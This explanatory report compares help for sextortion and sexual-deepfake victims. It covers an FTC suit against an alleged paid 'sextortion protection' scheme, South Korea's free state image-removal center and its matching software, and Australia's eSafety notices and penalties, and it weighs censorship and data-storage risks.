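Someone who searches the web for help with sextortion may find an advertisement before a free service. In October 2026, the FTC sued Digital Forensics Corporation, an Ohio company that sold "sextortion assistance", along with its owner, Dmitry Belkin, and related businesses. The FTC (2026) says a federal court has temporarily halted their activities.

The FTC alleges that businesses selling sextortion protection took in at least $60 million. CyberScoop's *FTC says ‘sextortion’ protection companies deceived customers about services* (2026) describes how they advertised on sites such as Google, YouTube and X to people looking for help. A first package cost between $1,499 and $20,000 and was supposed to include stopping the attack, tracing the blackmailer and reporting the evidence to the police.

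Smalley (2026) reported for the news site The Record that, according to the complaint, employees logged in to the customer's account and changed its settings to block the blackmailer, then invented chat transcripts to suggest that the threat was over. They also allegedly reused saved map coordinates, usually in Nigeria or the Philippines, as proof that they had located the culprit. If the allegations are true, people paid at least $1,499 for blocking, which the FBI has long recommended and which they could have done themselves for free in a few seconds.

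The sales calls allegedly followed a script that played on each customer's fears. Staff warned members of the military about a dishonorable discharge and married people about their in-laws. They also told victims that the police would not help, which is especially harmful because it steers people away from free help. After customers bought the first package, staff pressed them to spend thousands more on monitoring that the FTC says they never carried out.

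Unhappy customers had trouble warning others. The FTC alleges that the businesses sent them to a fake version of the Better Business Bureau's complaint site, gave some of them partial refunds only if they removed bad reviews, and paid Uber drivers to post fake testimonials with staged photos. One customer, writing in August 2026, was still paying for a contract agreed to three years earlier "out of sheer panic and fear".

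The company did not respond to The Record's request for comment, and the court has not yet ruled on the allegations. The customers described in the coverage are adults, since few teenagers could pay $1,499, though a panicked parent could. If every customer had bought only the cheapest package, the $60 million would have come from about 40,000 people. The true number is probably much lower because many paid more. All of them could afford to buy protection, but according to the FTC, they got less for their money than a teenager can get for free from Take It Down.

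## Public services that remove images for anyone: South Korea and Australia

Since 2018, a government-funded center in South Korea has searched the internet for sexual images of people who ask it for help and has pressed websites to delete them. The service is free, whereas customers of Digital Forensics Corporation allegedly paid for this kind of monitoring and never received it. Australia relies more on legal orders. Its online safety regulator can require a platform to remove an image, and a court can penalize anyone who refuses.

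### Sexual deepfakes on Telegram

In 2024, South Koreans learned from a series of cases that Telegram users were sharing sexual deepfakes of people they knew. The first case was at Seoul National University, and others followed in August at Inha University and among schoolchildren. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025) lists entertainers as targets, along with pupils, students, soldiers and other ordinary adults.

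South Korean police recorded 180 sexual deepfake offenses in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024, according to Human Rights Now (2026), a Japanese organization that visited the Korean agencies involved. Teenagers made up 80% of the suspects in 2024. Some of the increase may come from victims who reported older fakes after seeing the news, but the numbers have not fallen since. Police found 1,553 deepfake offenses in a 2025 crackdown (Jung, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*).

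Outsiders can't easily search a Telegram chat room, so victims often depend on someone they know to tell them about fakes there. *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* (김 and 안, 2026) describes a person who heard from a friend that an ordinary social media photo had become a sexual fake in a Telegram chat.

### How the Korean center takes a case

If the chemistry teacher lived in South Korea, she could report a nude deepfake of herself to the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response by phone or online. She would not need a police report, and the center would register her request within a day. She would supply the image or video, or a web address where it appears. If nobody seemed to have posted it yet, the center would watch for it to appear.

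This support lasts at least three years, according to *Placing Survivors First*, a United Nations Development Programme publication (Hwang, Han and Kim, 2025). The teacher would receive regular reports on what the center had found and deleted. One of 17 regional centers could also put her in touch with a counselor, doctor or lawyer.

The search software turns each video into what the center calls a "DNA value", a description of its colors, movement and changes of scene. It compares this with footage it collects around the clock from about 310 adult sites. The Asia Business Daily's *Disability Rights Center Deletes 1 Million Illegal Filming Files* reports that the software can recognize a copy that someone has flipped, sped up, subtitled or changed to black and white, and that the center puts its accuracy at over 99%. A staff member checks each match before asking a site to delete it.

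This search doesn't need a template of the teacher's face, but like hash matching, it may miss a second fake made from the same photo, which face search could help find. In June 2024, the national center had a working face search but lacked the money to prepare it for victims' cases. The city of Seoul's separate center combines image matching with face recognition, though five of its staff still have to monitor Telegram by hand.

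The national center also looks for suspected child sexual exploitation material that nobody has reported. An AI system searches 14 platforms using about 220 keywords and drafts reports for staff to approve. *Inside AI-powered fight against digital sex crimes* (Jung, 2026) reports that the average worker now processes 202 cases a day, up from about 21 in 2025.

### Getting a site to delete the image

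The center first writes to the site and, if the site refuses, to the company that hosts it. It can also ask the media regulator, the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), to have internet providers block access from South Korea. The KCSC decides on sexual images within 24 hours, and Korean companies almost always comply, usually within about a day.

Foreign hosts are harder to persuade. Some refuse because the image doesn't show enough of the body, or because nothing in it proves who the person is. The Asia Business Daily's *A Night-and-Day Battle Against Digital Sexual Crimes* explains that regular viewers may still know who she is from the image's title alone. The woman in the Instagram case had the same problem with Meta, one that a film star would rarely face. The Korean center can at least vouch for an unknown woman in an official letter.

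The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law, has made the center's work easier. The center used to send such letters to foreign companies only when Korean police were investigating. After the act passed, platforms began setting up channels for removal requests, and the center started using these channels even in cases police weren't investigating.

### Results in 2025

The center helped 10,637 people in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes*. The deepfake column below also includes other edited sexual images.

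| Group | All victims | Deepfake victims |
|---|---|---|
| Women and girls | 8,019 (75%) | 1,581 (98%) |
| Men and boys | 2,618 (25%) | 35 (2%) |
| Teenagers and people in their twenties | 8,258 (78%) | 91% |
| Everyone | 10,637 | 1,616 |

Of all the victims, 3,052 were 19 or younger, as Jung (2026), in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, reported.

The center handled 318,020 deletion requests that year, about 30 per victim. The average understates the work in the worst cases, because many people came fearing that an image would spread, and some of them had nothing to delete. Few people with a job or schoolwork could file 30 requests on their own and keep checking whether the images had come back.

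Sites did not fulfill 28.5% of the center's requests. If that share applies to the full total, sites removed about 227,000 items and left about 91,000 online. A victim with 30 copies would still have eight or nine online on average. Refusals probably cluster on particular sites, so some victims get everything removed while others are refused repeatedly by the same site.

The government also says it has helped roughly 53,000 victims since 2018, according to *Even after deletion, it went back up* (Kim, 2026). That is the sum of the annual totals, so a person who needed help in three years is counted three times. Counting only each year's new victims gives about 36,000 people. The difference is a sign of how long these cases last. In 2025, the number of new victims fell by 10%, while the number receiving continued help rose by 26%.

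### Sites abroad, and people who never call

At least 95.5% of the sites whose servers the center could locate were hosted outside South Korea, including about 71% in the United States. An agreement with NCMEC helped raise the deletion rate on US servers from zero to 40%, but more sites then began using servers in other countries.

Pressing a company that provides services to a site can work better than requesting the deletion of each image. The center once found that a Canadian company had registered the web address of an illegal adult site. With help from a Canadian child protection organization, it persuaded the company to cooperate, which led to the deletion of about 17,000 images. In May 2026, the government set up an eight-person team to pursue whole sites in this way. South Korea already had penalties for refusing to delete illegal images, but the authorities had almost never imposed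 them.

The totals also omit people who don't know about a fake or are afraid to report it. The Korea Times (2026) reported that victim-blaming remained high in a national survey. The head of the center's deletion team has said that many people hesitate because they think contacting the center means reporting a crime. The 1,616 deepfake victims include only people who sought help, and the true number could be many times higher.

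### Australia's notices and penalties

In Australia, the teacher could report a fake to the eSafety Commissioner, the independent online safety regulator, or authorize someone else to report it. eSafety (2025) uses the term "image-based abuse" for the sharing of NCII, including deepfakes. The legal definition is broader than the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It can cover images of someone in underwear in a private setting, or of a woman without the religious clothing she always wears in public. The Instagram video of the woman in the tight dress would have been more likely to qualify for removal under this law.

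A complaint can go through four steps:

1. eSafety checks whether the image is intimate and whether the person consented to its being shared.
2. It usually asks the platform informally to remove the image.
3. If that fails, it can issue a formal notice to the platform, the hosting company or the person who posted the image. They normally have 24 hours to comply.
4. If they don't, eSafety can ask the Federal Court for a penalty. At 2025 rates, the maximum was A$165,000 for an individual and A$825,000 for a company for each violation.

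eSafety rarely needs formal notices in a related scheme for cyberbullying of children. Between mid-2021 and the end of 2025, it received 11,573 complaints, of which 4,945 met the legal threshold. It sent online services only three formal removal notices, according to records released by eSafety (2026). Informal requests may work because companies know that an order could follow.

The best-known penalty for image-based abuse involved Anthony Rotondo, who had posted sexual deepfakes of high-profile Australian women on the site MrDeepFakes. When eSafety sent him a removal notice in 2023, he was living abroad and replied that it meant nothing to him. Police arrested him after he later traveled to Australia, and in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500. The case took about two years, and the court's orders were easier to enforce because he had entered the country.

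eSafety reports a 98% success rate in getting intimate images taken down. This can't be compared directly with South Korea's 71.5%. The Korean center counts each request, and about half of its requests concern illegal sites that have little reason to cooperate. eSafety's rate also depends on which complaints it includes. Suppose that 1,000 people complained, eSafety sought removal for 300 of them, and sites removed 294 images. The success rate would be 98%, although most of the people who complained would have had nothing removed.

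In the second half of 2025, eSafety received more than 2,000 reports of sexual extortion. Men and boys made up 85% of the victims, according to Rintoul in *Big tech failing to detect sextortion with Australian cases continuing to rise*. In South Korea, women and girls made up 75% of victims, but the Australian count covers only extortion, so it is weak evidence of who appears in deepfakes.

### What each service asks of a victim

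| Demand | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Money | None | None |
| An account on the platform | None | None |
| Evidence | The image or its web address | Details of the image and where it appears |
| A police report | Usually none | None |
| Repeated searching | The center searches for at least three years | The victim or someone she knows usually has to find new copies |

Neither service sets a minimum number of followers or requires a selfie video. The main difference, shown in the last row, is that a Korean victim can stop looking for her own image, while an Australian may have to keep checking. eSafety also deals with specific images, so it can act on a Grok picture of the teacher, but this power doesn't prevent Grok from making another.

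Both services would help the teacher much less with the other two fakes, the one of her drunk in class and the one promoting a cryptocurrency. The Korean center handles only sexual material. Another Korean law lets anyone ask an online service to remove content that defames them or invades their privacy, and the online service can hide disputed content for up to 30 days. But the teacher would have to find the video of her drunk and make the request herself.

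Australia has a separate scheme for adults who face serious online abuse, which received 3,642 complaints in 2024–25 (eSafety, 2026). The drunk video might qualify if its maker meant to cause her serious harm. The advertisement probably wouldn't, because the scammer wants her neighbors' money and may not care what happens to her.

### State power over speech

A public body that can have images removed without a trial could also suppress lawful speech. The KCSC responds that its members and staff work as civilians, that it acts only after publication, and that it usually sends companies requests rather than orders. But companies accept about 97% of the requests, partly because they fear public criticism if they refuse, so a request can have much the same effect as an order. The KCSC also blocks foreign pornography sites in general, even when the performers agreed to appear.

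This is a reason to keep the power to remove intimate images narrow. Whether an image is sexual and whether the person agreed to its publication are usually easier to judge than whether a joke is cruel or a political claim is fair. In 2024, eSafety used its adult abuse scheme, which is not limited to intimate images, to order X to remove a Canadian activist's post about an Australian transgender man. A tribunal overturned the order on appeal more than a year later, in July 2025, because it was not satisfied that the activist had meant to cause serious harm. Extending removal powers to every kind of deepfake would help the teacher with the drunk video, but it would also bring officials many more disputes like this one.

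### Storing the images

Unlike StopNCII, the Korean center has to keep sensitive material to search for it. A leak could hurt thousands of people who went to the center for protection. Hwang and colleagues also acknowledge that using AI to analyze intimate images raises ethical concerns.

The center limits who sees the images. When a reporter visited in February 2025, the deletion team stopped work so nobody else would see the screens. The center's newer AI system blurs images by default. But the center could not avoid the risk by relying only on a service like StopNCII, because the adult sites it searches have not agreed to check fingerprints. A reasonable compromise would be to let victims choose a fingerprint-only search, and to delete the originals when support ends.

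### Public removal without fame

The Korean center had a budget of about 4.4 billion won in 2025, or roughly 410,000 won ($300) for each person it helped. The true cost is higher because police, regulators and regional centers also contribute. By comparison, Keanu Reeves pays more than $300 a month for private monitoring. A government can therefore provide years of searching to ordinary people at a modest cost. Most of the Korean center's clients are young people.

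Fame can still help sometimes, such as when a foreign host wants proof of who is in a picture. It may also influence which cases regulators take to court, since Rotondo's victims were well known. But a website operator who ignores the Korean government is unlikely to comply with an actor's lawyer. For a private person with a sexual deepfake online, living in a country with a service like these may help more than fame would.
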